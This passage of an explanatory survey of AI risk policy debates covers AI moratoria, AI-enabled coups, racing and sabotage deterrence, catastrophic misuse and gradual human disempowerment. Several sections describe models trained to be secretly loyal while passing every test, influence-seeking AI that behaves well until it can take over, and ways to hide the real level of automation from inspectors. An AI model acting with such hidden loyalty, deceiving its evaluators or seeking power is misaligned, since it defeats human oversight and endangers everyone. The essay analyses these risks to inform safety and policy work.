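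A national moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it might remain in place after it has stopped being useful. He thinks this risk is smaller if officials adopt the moratorium as a practical safety measure than if a mass movement wins it by condemning the idea of superintelligence. But other countries could continue development, so a country that imposed a ban would be more likely to lose its influence over superintelligence than to prevent it from being built.

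Bostrom thinks an international prohibition is the type of pause most likely to become permanent, especially if it is strict enough to work, because development could then continue nowhere. Under looser enforcement, it would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. Lifting a ban could also be difficult. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, either the United States or China could presumably veto the decision. Bostrom is more open to a limited agreement in which the two countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest AI centres are idle.

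### What earlier moratoria show

Barnett sorts past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The table lists the main cases and adds some later history.

| Technology | Restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Voluntary moratorium by biologists, 1974 | Ended in 1975, when scientists agreed on safety rules |
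| Gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) | Pause in US government funding, 2014 | Ended in 2017, when a new review process replaced it |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Moratorium by the nuclear powers, 1958 | Broke down in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned these tests but allowed underground ones |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Three-month moratorium on older reactors, 2011 | Became a full phase-out; the last reactors closed in 2023 |
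| Nuclear power in the United States | No ban, but increasingly strict regulation | Capacity roughly flat since 1990 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in many countries from the late 1990s | Still in force |
| Editing the genes of human embryos for pregnancy | Bans or moratoria in many countries | Still in force, with at least one known violation |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best example of a pause that worked as its organisers intended. Biologists feared that certain experiments might create dangerous microbes, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone them. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The pause was easier to end because the people who called for it wanted to do the research themselves, had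 planned a meeting to decide what came next, and could restart with the safest experiments and learn from them.

Superintelligence has few of these advantages. Researchers can test weaker systems step by step, but if MIRI is right, they may learn little from those tests about a system strong enough to take over. The decision also would not be made by a small profession whose members mostly wanted to continue.

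Germany's experience shows that a pause with an end date can still become permanent. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government shut its oldest reactors for three months, and most of them never reopened. Germany's opposition to nuclear power predated the moratorium. An earlier government had legislated a phase-out in 2002, and the decision to extend the reactors' lives was only a few months old when the accident happened. The pause gave this established movement an opportunity, and a temporary halt to AI could do the same if a large part of the public already wanted the technology gone.

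Regulation had a similar effect in the United States without a moratorium, as companies could legally build nuclear plants but rarely did. Barnett blames regulators who could keep adding requirements with no obvious limit, although high construction costs and cheap natural gas also contributed. Both countries had other sources of electricity, which made it easier to do without new reactors, while China kept building them.

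Human cloning has been banned for a quarter of a century, but few people want to clone themselves and a country gains almost nothing by allowing it. The ban on editing embryos has faced a more serious test. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The ban survived a violation by a scientist whose own government did not support him, but an AI ban might have to survive violations by governments.

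The history of nuclear testing is closer in that respect, because the technology mattered to powerful states. The 1958 moratorium, which Barnett treats as the beginning of a lasting ban, collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The treaty that followed reduced fallout but let governments keep the capability they valued, because they could still develop weapons through underground tests. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

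These cases show that a temporary restriction can outlive its original purpose, especially where few people gain from lifting it. Barnett chose a handful of examples and did not count all government restrictions, so the cases don't show how often this happens. All of the restrictions have lasted less than a century, so they don't show that any restriction is permanent. None was a worldwide halt to a technology expected to bring great wealth and military power. The closest cases suggest that such a halt would be hard to sustain, though future governments could have better tools for enforcing one.

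### Would the incentives to build wear it down?

Mowshowitz thinks a lasting ban is unlikely mainly because so many people would gain by breaking it. He notes that some opponents of a pause claim both that nobody can stop AI and that a little too much fear could stop it forever. Both claims could be true of different periods or policies, but people should worry less about the second the more confident they are of the first.

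Barnett's own argument gives reasons to doubt that a pause would hold. He points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though most governments would benefit, because each haven gains so much by staying open. A country that built advanced AI while others held back could gain far more. Barnett also estimated in 2023 that it might eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which then cost on the order of $1 million. MIRI's draft treaty sets its training limit at the same number of operations. Barnett concludes that an indefinite pause would need something like a world government. A pause might therefore lead to such a government, or it might fail first. One commenter on his essay argued that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted global totalitarianism.

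In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once stopped, would never restart. She compares it to the fear of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters say, future people are unlikely to forget about it. She suspects that those who worry see the present generation as much more capable of deciding than later ones.

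Her reply works well for an ordinary law that a later parliament could repeal, but less well for a regime that controls what people may say or build, since future people might want to restart AI development and be unable to. It also doesn't account for people who die while others are deciding. Still, anyone who doubts that future generations would choose wisely should explain why the present one, which knows much less about AI safety, would choose better.

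Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it "a false dichotomy." Both hope for a future with superintelligence, and Yudkowsky spent several years trying to build it as quickly as possible before concluding that alignment would not come automatically. Bostrom observes that they nevertheless propose a treaty of unlimited duration, and that their idea for eventually making the transition to superintelligence involves a team of genetically engineered geniuses. If that meant editing embryos, it would conflict with one of the lasting bans in the table. Their intention to build superintelligence eventually is sincere, but that leaves open how a government several decades from now would decide that it was time to do so.

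Mowshowitz would accept some risk to avoid a permanent halt, more than 2% but far less than 50%. Forced to choose, he would rather humanity never built AGI than face the risk he expects from building it under current conditions. Bensinger, by contrast, regards never building it as unacceptable, but he believes people are much more likely to react too little to the danger than too much.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

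The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence includes conditions for ending it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. In its single sentence, quoted in the announcement *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

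People disagree about what kind of halt the statement calls for. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause that campaigners had demanded in 2023. The statement sets no end date, but it does not require the halt to be permanent, and someone could sign it and still hope to see superintelligence within twenty years.

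The conditions rebut the charge that supporters of a ban never want superintelligence, but superintelligence could still be postponed endlessly. The statement does not define "broad consensus" or "strong support", or say who would judge whether they exist. Scientists might never agree that they can control something much more intelligent than themselves. The public could also withhold its consent for reasons unrelated to safety, such as jobs or religious belief. Many signatories favor this, since they think a decision that affects everyone should need everyone's support. Bostrom would see it as the kind of discretion that allows a ban to continue indefinitely. A law based on the statement would have to settle these details, which the statement could hardly do in one sentence.

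Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. Countries can agree to stop without sharing much, but approving further work together is harder because they might have to show each other their algorithms and other valuable secrets so that everyone could check the safety tests. Negotiators may therefore be tempted to agree on the halt first and leave the restart for later. Carlsmith warns that they might need a restart plan quickly if the halt failed to stop all progress. A halt that held firmly would put little pressure on anyone to design the restart, which is a further concern for those who fear the halt would become permanent.

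### Speed, short pauses and end dates

People who fear that superintelligence will never arrive generally want quick progress towards AGI and reserve any pause for the final stage. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his timing models, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once AGI-ready systems exist, because researchers could then study those systems and use them to help with safety work. An early pause gives researchers less to study, and if people decided it had been pointless, they might refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

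The same outlook also affects how someone would judge laws with other purposes. Restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and rules that make it harder to lay off workers could all slow AI a little. Someone with Bostrom's concerns would usually count that delay against such a law, even if it was worth having for other reasons.

Barnett prefers measures that let development continue, such as mandatory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems. But licensing could lead to the problem he warns about in nuclear power, where plants remained legal while the requirements grew. A licence would protect against a permanent halt only if the law stated what a company had to show and required the regulator to decide within a set time. Bostrom accepts that, in theory, permission based on safety standards might be better than an outright ban, but he doubts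 that anyone could define the standards precisely enough.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, addresses repeated postponement more directly. Supporters of the halt would have to win the argument again at each renewal, whereas under an open-ended ban the burden falls on those who want to lift it. Legislators could still renew the law indefinitely, and Germany's three-month moratorium shows that a short limit matters little once opinion has turned. The clause helps most when a halt would otherwise continue only because nobody had reconsidered it.

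Sunset clauses also create a problem for anyone who thinks alignment will take a long time. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown. The group favors preventing the development of existentially dangerous AI until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely. A law that expired after a year or two would probably lapse before then, and companies could resume training.

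Short waiting periods are very unlikely to become permanent, but they also delay AI progress only slightly. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days between models. Lifland estimates that if this began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Bostrom could easily accept a delay that short, while Lifland considers the proposal a good first step and wants a longer wait.

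## People using obedient AI to seize power or cause mass destruction

Most proposals for safety tests and waiting periods aim to find out whether a model will do what people want. Some writers worry more about obedient models, because an AI system that follows instructions perfectly will help a president planning a coup or a cult planning a massacre unless someone has built it to refuse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat takeover by humans and new destructive technologies as separate challenges from alignment, some of which may arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help. They reject the common belief that everything depends on alignment, with humanity either failing at it and losing control or succeeding and letting AI solve its other problems.

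They also expect events to move too fast for ordinary institutions. They estimate that AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people still deliberated at their usual pace. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

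Preventing a seizure of power and preventing mass destruction call for opposite policies. People who fear that a few leaders will control the strongest AI want to spread access and authority more widely, while those who fear that a murderous individual will get a dangerous capability want to restrict access, which leaves the capability with a few people.

### Why rulers need other people

Every ruler so far has depended on many people's cooperation. Rulers need soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops did not carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

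Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with machines no longer has to win them over. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and describe three risk factors.

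One risk is AI that is openly loyal to whoever leads an institution. An army that buys autonomous weapons has to decide whose orders they follow, and the simplest design makes them obey the chain of command, with the head of state at the top. Machines built only to obey would carry out illegal orders that a human officer might refuse. This could happen without a plot, because governments have ordinary reasons to replace people with machines, such as saving money and sparing soldiers' lives. A leader might notice the opportunity to seize power only afterwards.

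The head of an AI company, or an engineer with enough access, could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in every test. If the company then used that model to help build its successors, the loyalty could pass to later generations. Armed forces might install those later models in military robots, which would perform ordinary duties until they joined a coup. A few compromised units might be enough, since small forces have carried out successful coups by seizing key sites while the rest of the army stood aside.

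The third risk factor is exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. If a company automates its own research and its models improve rapidly, a few executives or officials might for a while command the equivalent of a vast expert workforce, using models without the public version's restrictions, while courts, legislators and journalists have only older models. Those executives or officials could use this advantage to build influence until they were strong enough to take over openly.

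### Doubts about AI-enabled coups

Such a coup could succeed only if many people failed at their jobs. Legislators would have to pay for an army that answered to one person, and inspectors would have to miss a hidden loyalty in thousands of machines. Competing developers would also have to fall far behind, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they would. Catching up with the best models may be easier than pushing ahead of them. Competitors can train their own systems on a leading model's answers, and well-resourced states can steal the model itself. AI companies generally reach only the second or third level on a five-level security scale whose fifth level would stop a top-priority operation by such a state.

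These points make a coup through exclusive access to advanced AI less likely, because the plotters' opponents would probably have comparable AI. They matter much less for a head of state who already commands the country's only army, because that leader needs only forces that won't refuse orders, not a technological lead.

Plotters would also have to trust the AI, because they would have removed the people who could have monitored it. A misaligned system might take power for itself, so an attempted human takeover could end as an AI takeover. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes any attempt more dangerous for everyone else. It also offers no protection if developers have solved alignment, since the AI would then hand power to the plotter as instructed.

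Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose checks on developers and governments. Developers would adopt and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent institutions. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's models could not compromise an entire army. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. They think some of this has to happen before AI starts improving very rapidly, because agreements to share power become much harder to reach once it is clear who holds it.

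Audits and refusals protect people only as long as nobody can secretly retrain the model. The most important safeguard is therefore to limit who can change a deployed system and to set how many others must approve the change. If a law meant to prevent coups gave a single ministry authority over these changes, that ministry would have the means to carry out a coup itself.

### The fear that a rival state gets there first

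In Washington, the most influential version of this worry concerns a foreign government, usually China's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. People who share this worry usually oppose rules that would slow American companies and support measures to slow foreign ones, such as export controls on advanced chips.

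Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing to build AGI: AGI is feasible soon; a state that controls it while its rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely; national security depends heavily on which state gets that advantage; and at least one rival is already racing or probably will. On these assumptions, two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. The table gives their payoffs, with country A's first in each pair.

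| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this view understates the danger of a race. Solving alignment would remove only one of the catastrophes they consider credible. Someone could still use aligned AI to seize power, a state that feared falling behind could start a preventive war, and society could break down under rapid disruption or gradually hand its decisions over to machines. Addressing these dangers takes legislation, negotiation and public debate, which need time and openness, and a race reduces both.

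A race also makes safety research less useful. In a simple model from Carlsmith, development is safe as long as a developer's capabilities stay below the level it knows how to handle. Tests can show that a developer is about to cross that level, but this helps little if the race keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

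For these reasons, they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. That change alone does not make holding back the better choice, because 1 is still more than 0. They are unsure whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that a state can influence what its rival does.

Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability *q*. With the lower payoff, A can expect 3*q* from holding back and 4 − 3*q* from racing, so holding back is better when *q* is above two thirds. With the original payoff of 2, *q* would have to be above four fifths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the more dangerous the race, the less sure A has to be that B will follow its example. If a race was likely enough to end in extinction, A might do better to hold back even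 against a rival that was certain to race, because being dominated would be less bad than taking that risk.

Whether China is racing matters a great deal here. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little public sign that it is. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces claims of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources, many in the technology industry. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has let Nvidia sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China. But public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, and China might start racing because it believes the United States already is.

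Aschenbrenner responds to worries about misalignment by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of its lead to do safety work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to wait passively while the United States pulls ahead and then accept American terms. It also requires an American government that cares about alignment, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. A secret national project under presidential control would create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

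Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing is more convincing as long as the leading countries stay close together, because racing then gains a country only a small and fragile advantage while increasing the danger for everyone. They acknowledge that AI systems able to improve their own algorithms might turn a small lead into a large one. Someone who expects that to happen within months and trusts their own government much more than its rival will still find the case for racing hard to give up. Rendall and colleagues suggest that even rivals could work together on safety research, because whichever country deployed superintelligence first would then know more about aligning it.

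### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also try to stop each other from achieving AI dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They expect that a state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying. The three think the major powers are already in roughly this position, and they want to make it more stable.

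Officials in an AI race might tolerate a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was losing to a rival, much as some people said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

The policy researcher Oscar Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, using China as the state that feels threatened. China has to expect that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (70% likely, in Delaney's view). It then has to attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months (60%), and the United States has to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. This estimate is open to the same doubts as Carlsmith's estimate of takeover risk, but it shows that someone can take the logic of deterrence seriously and still expect deterrence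 to fail.

The main objection is that sabotage could escalate into a war between nuclear powers, because nobody knows which AI project would justify an attack. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. A country could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time without giving its rival an obvious moment to intervene. The rival might then act too late, or panic and act too early on poor intelligence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower starting a war over research that looked harmless, but they note that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Cuba.

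Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the danger of escalation comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist with or without their proposal. They want states to agree on graduated steps of sabotage, talk regularly about what each would not tolerate, and eventually inspect one another's data centres. They suggest "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human involvement, as a threshold. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be.

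The recursion threshold may come too late to help. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, writing in a personal capacity, points out that the proposal works only if outsiders can detect dangerous progress in time to interrupt it. He thinks recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts range from months to years. Even on that slower schedule, a foreign intelligence agency would have to tell whether a company's AI does most of its research or all of it, and a few supervising engineers could make full automation look partial.

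Their point about escalation is only partly convincing. States would fear a rival's superintelligence even if nobody threatened sabotage, and talks and inspections would probably calm that fear. But states could hold talks and allow inspections without the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's best reason for keeping the threat is that wary governments may not accept inspections unless the alternative is worse. Deterrence also works better when data centres remain exposed to attack. Delaney notes that a supporter of deterrence might therefore want American developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, which would also make their models easier for other states to steal.

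### Dangerous knowledge in many hands

States can deter each other because they have something to lose and can be located. Deterrence may not work on a small group that wants to cause mass death, because it may have nothing to lose and be hard to find. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

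Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would act destructively even if doing so badly harmed them. Those few matter because the world's population is so large. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy civilisation and had a cheap way to do it, there would be about 800 such people.

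The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) builds on this hypothesis in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but an engineered pathogen is a plausible candidate. The understanding that leads to cures can also lead to weapons, as quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and the atomic bomb. Superintelligence would speed up all of science, so discoveries that might have taken centuries could come quickly, and people with little expertise could use them.

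Some people want to end the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders went from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. Its chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people and harmed thousands, far fewer than the leaders had hoped. Nielsen thinks that such groups have mostly lacked competence, which a superintelligent adviser would supply.

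Nielsen accepts that a well-aligned model would refuse to help such people, but does not expect every model to be aligned in that sense. Armed forces and some idealists will want systems that answer any question, and developers can reuse alignment techniques to build them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make a model with downloadable weights much more helpful for dangerous biology. Nielsen expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than aligned ones, because "understand reality" is a clear engineering target, while people will always disagree about which truths a machine should withhold.

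### Nielsen's case against starting with rogue AI

Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether humans or machines use it. He thinks the usual emphasis on AI escaping human control has caused two mistakes. Many people find that scenario implausible because they are used to technology that humans control, so they reject existential risk altogether. Those who believe it often go to work on alignment, which makes AI more useful and profitable and so brings the dangerous capabilities closer.

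His example of the second mistake is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, it made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed with the public, and that success helped set off the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen says many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or a similar outcome more likely. He does not oppose alignment itself, but compares it to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but not enough to reach the Olympics. Later work has also found that better alignment can raise the risk of misuse.

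His first complaint is plausible, but his evidence is his own conversations, not a study of how people form their views. Stories about terrorists might also put off people who would have taken a runaway machine seriously. Treating takeover as just another case of a vulnerable world also hides a difference in the defenses each threat requires. Police and public health agencies might stop a cult with a superintelligent adviser, but if MIRI is right, they could not stop a superintelligence acting for itself, however good they were at stopping people.

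### Institutions that adapt, and defences that hold

Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that society has usually let people innovate and dealt with the problems as they arose, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. On this view, society could handle dangerous biology the same way, by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for genetic material and relying on police and intelligence agencies, all with help from AI. He adds that someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times more destructive power would have expected ruin, yet people developed law and democratic government, which have helped to contain that power.

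He expects this approach to work well in the short term, but he worries that it relies on capabilities growing slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and sudden jumps have surprised experts before. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to President Truman, called the atomic bomb project a foolish mistake and predicted that the bomb would never go off. Defence may also be harder than attack for reasons that no institution can change.

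But the history of nuclear weapons gives the sceptics some support. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed that a crude weapon could be very simple, and at least two people later produced plausible amateur designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Controlling a scarce ingredient can therefore protect people even after the knowledge has spread. Biological weapons require fewer scarce ingredients, which is one reason people with this fear worry about them most.

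Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. They propose that governments track advanced chips, developers protect their models from theft, and only vetted scientists get AI help with sensitive biology. This could work as long as only a few developers have models with these capabilities. Falling costs shorten that period, and the rules on who may download a model's weights become a central dispute.

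Bostrom considered extreme surveillance as a remedy for a world in which any individual could cause a catastrophe. The authorities would watch people closely enough to intervene before anyone finished preparing an attack. He did not recommend building such a system now. Anyone who used AI to seize a government that had one would inherit a ready-made system for finding opponents.

Nielsen prefers to strengthen defences outside the AI companies. He supports differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and he asks people who work on safety whether they are making AI companies more powerful or building capacity in the rest of society. Better disease surveillance, faster vaccine production and more secure software would reduce the harm from an attack whichever model the attacker used, and none of them requires deciding who can be trusted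 with superintelligence. Nielsen admits he does not see a complete path to safety this way. The work also pays less than building AI, so governments and charities would have to fund much of it before a disaster showed it was needed.

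## Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose influence over those in power without a coup, as companies, public agencies and households each hand work to AI because it is cheaper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control this way, and perhaps the means to survive, even if no AI system ever tried to take over.

They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People deliberately control these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. Nobody has ever seen a society without this dependence, so its contribution is easy to overlook.

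If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, companies and governments would no longer depend on human workers. People would also have less deliberate control over these institutions, because people without money cannot boycott anything, and a government that needs nothing from its citizens has less reason to respect their votes. Markets and bureaucracies already reward some behaviour that harms people, such as selling addictive products, and capable AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than human managers do.

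### The economy, culture and the state

Workers have historically received about 60% of US income. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that money would go to whoever owned the machines, and businesses would increasingly produce for those owners and for one another. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its competitors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this process continuing until people without paid work cannot afford basic necessities, which could happen even while total output was growing quickly.

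Culture would no longer depend on human minds to produce and spread ideas. AI systems could write most of the news, songs and arguments, and act as friends and advisers to the people who consume them. The material that held attention best would spread furthest, including material that exploited loneliness or anger. People would still have opinions but would play a much smaller part in forming them.

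The state could become very efficient while ordinary people lost their role in it. AI could draft laws, assess taxes and police the streets, perhaps under rules too complicated for any citizen or legislator to understand. Elections might continue, but officials would no longer depend on millions of people turning up for work.

Each of these changes makes the others worse, as taxation shows. In 2024, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue. If AI replaced most workers, revenue from wages would collapse, and the government would instead tax the profits of AI companies and use some of the money to support people without jobs. This may work well at first, but the government would then depend on a few companies for its budget, and its citizens would cost it more than they paid in taxes.

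Countries that live on oil or similar income, which political scientists call rentier states, do not need their people's taxes, and many are unresponsive to the public. A government funded by AI companies would have a similar reason to side with those companies, for example when a town objected to a data centre. Residents could not threaten to strike and would have little money to campaign. They might also get their news and political advice from the same companies' products. Each defeat would leave them with less influence over the next decision.

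Norway has large oil revenues and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, so oil wealth does not always weaken democracy. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still relies on Norwegians to staff its ministries, schools and army. A fully automated state would not rely on its citizens for this work.

### Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web

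Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. AI would make easily measured goals much easier to pursue but would help much less with goals that are hard to measure. A police force aiming to reduce reported crime might do so by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints.

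For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without AI, which would itself be pursuing measurable goals. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper." He expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

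His second scenario ends suddenly. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well for as long as doing so gained them more of it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off failures in many automated systems at once, when society could no longer recover. Generals might find that their orders had no effect.

Christiano's two scenarios describe what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, doubts that aligning each system separately would be enough. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that automates management so well that companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs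 no human input. They sell people cheap goods for years, so courts that judge companies by the benefit to consumers find nothing to punish. Eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch tells three versions of the story. In the first, managers lose their jobs before engineers do. In the second, engineers go first. In the third, the banks automate instead of being left behind. All three end the same way because competition drives the process, whoever carries out each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one member. Similarly, shutting down or reforming a single AI company would leave a gap for its competitors to fill.

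### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis gives these fears a place in the theory of existential risk by including long series of smaller harms. Ord had excluded such series by defining an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. The harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario are manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, which researchers usually treat as problems of ethics or social policy. If these harms can add up to an irreversible collapse, work on surveillance or online manipulation may also reduce existential risk, and the researchers who study these harms and those who study existential risk have less to disagree about than they think.

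Her hypothesis resembles Christiano's bang more than his whimper, because it ends with a shock to a society that has become too fragile to withstand it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that requires no collapse, in which the economy could be in excellent condition but have stopped serving people. Backup systems and stress tests would help a fragile society survive a shock, but they would not help people living under robust institutions that no longer needed them.

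### Would anyone stop it?

Critch argues that human control could decline even if each AI follows its instructions. One objection is that aligned AI would warn people. An automated chief executive that served its shareholders would tell the board that the company was helping to create a world nobody wanted, and it could negotiate with other companies' AI systems to change course. Critch answers that the board may already have told it to stop asking. Meetings with humans slow a company down, so each board gives its AI more freedom to keep up, while wishing that every other board would give its AI less.

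This reply explains how companies could get into trouble, but not why very capable negotiators could not get them out. Critch regards such bargaining as a separate research problem that needs more attention, and competition law may forbid some of the necessary agreements. Critics also point out that a hugely productive economy could keep everyone alive with a tiny fraction of its output. Critch accepts this for the long run, but thinks that in the early rush, companies that ignored human needs would grow faster than those that did not. Nobody has a good estimate of how much faster they would grow, which is the important question.

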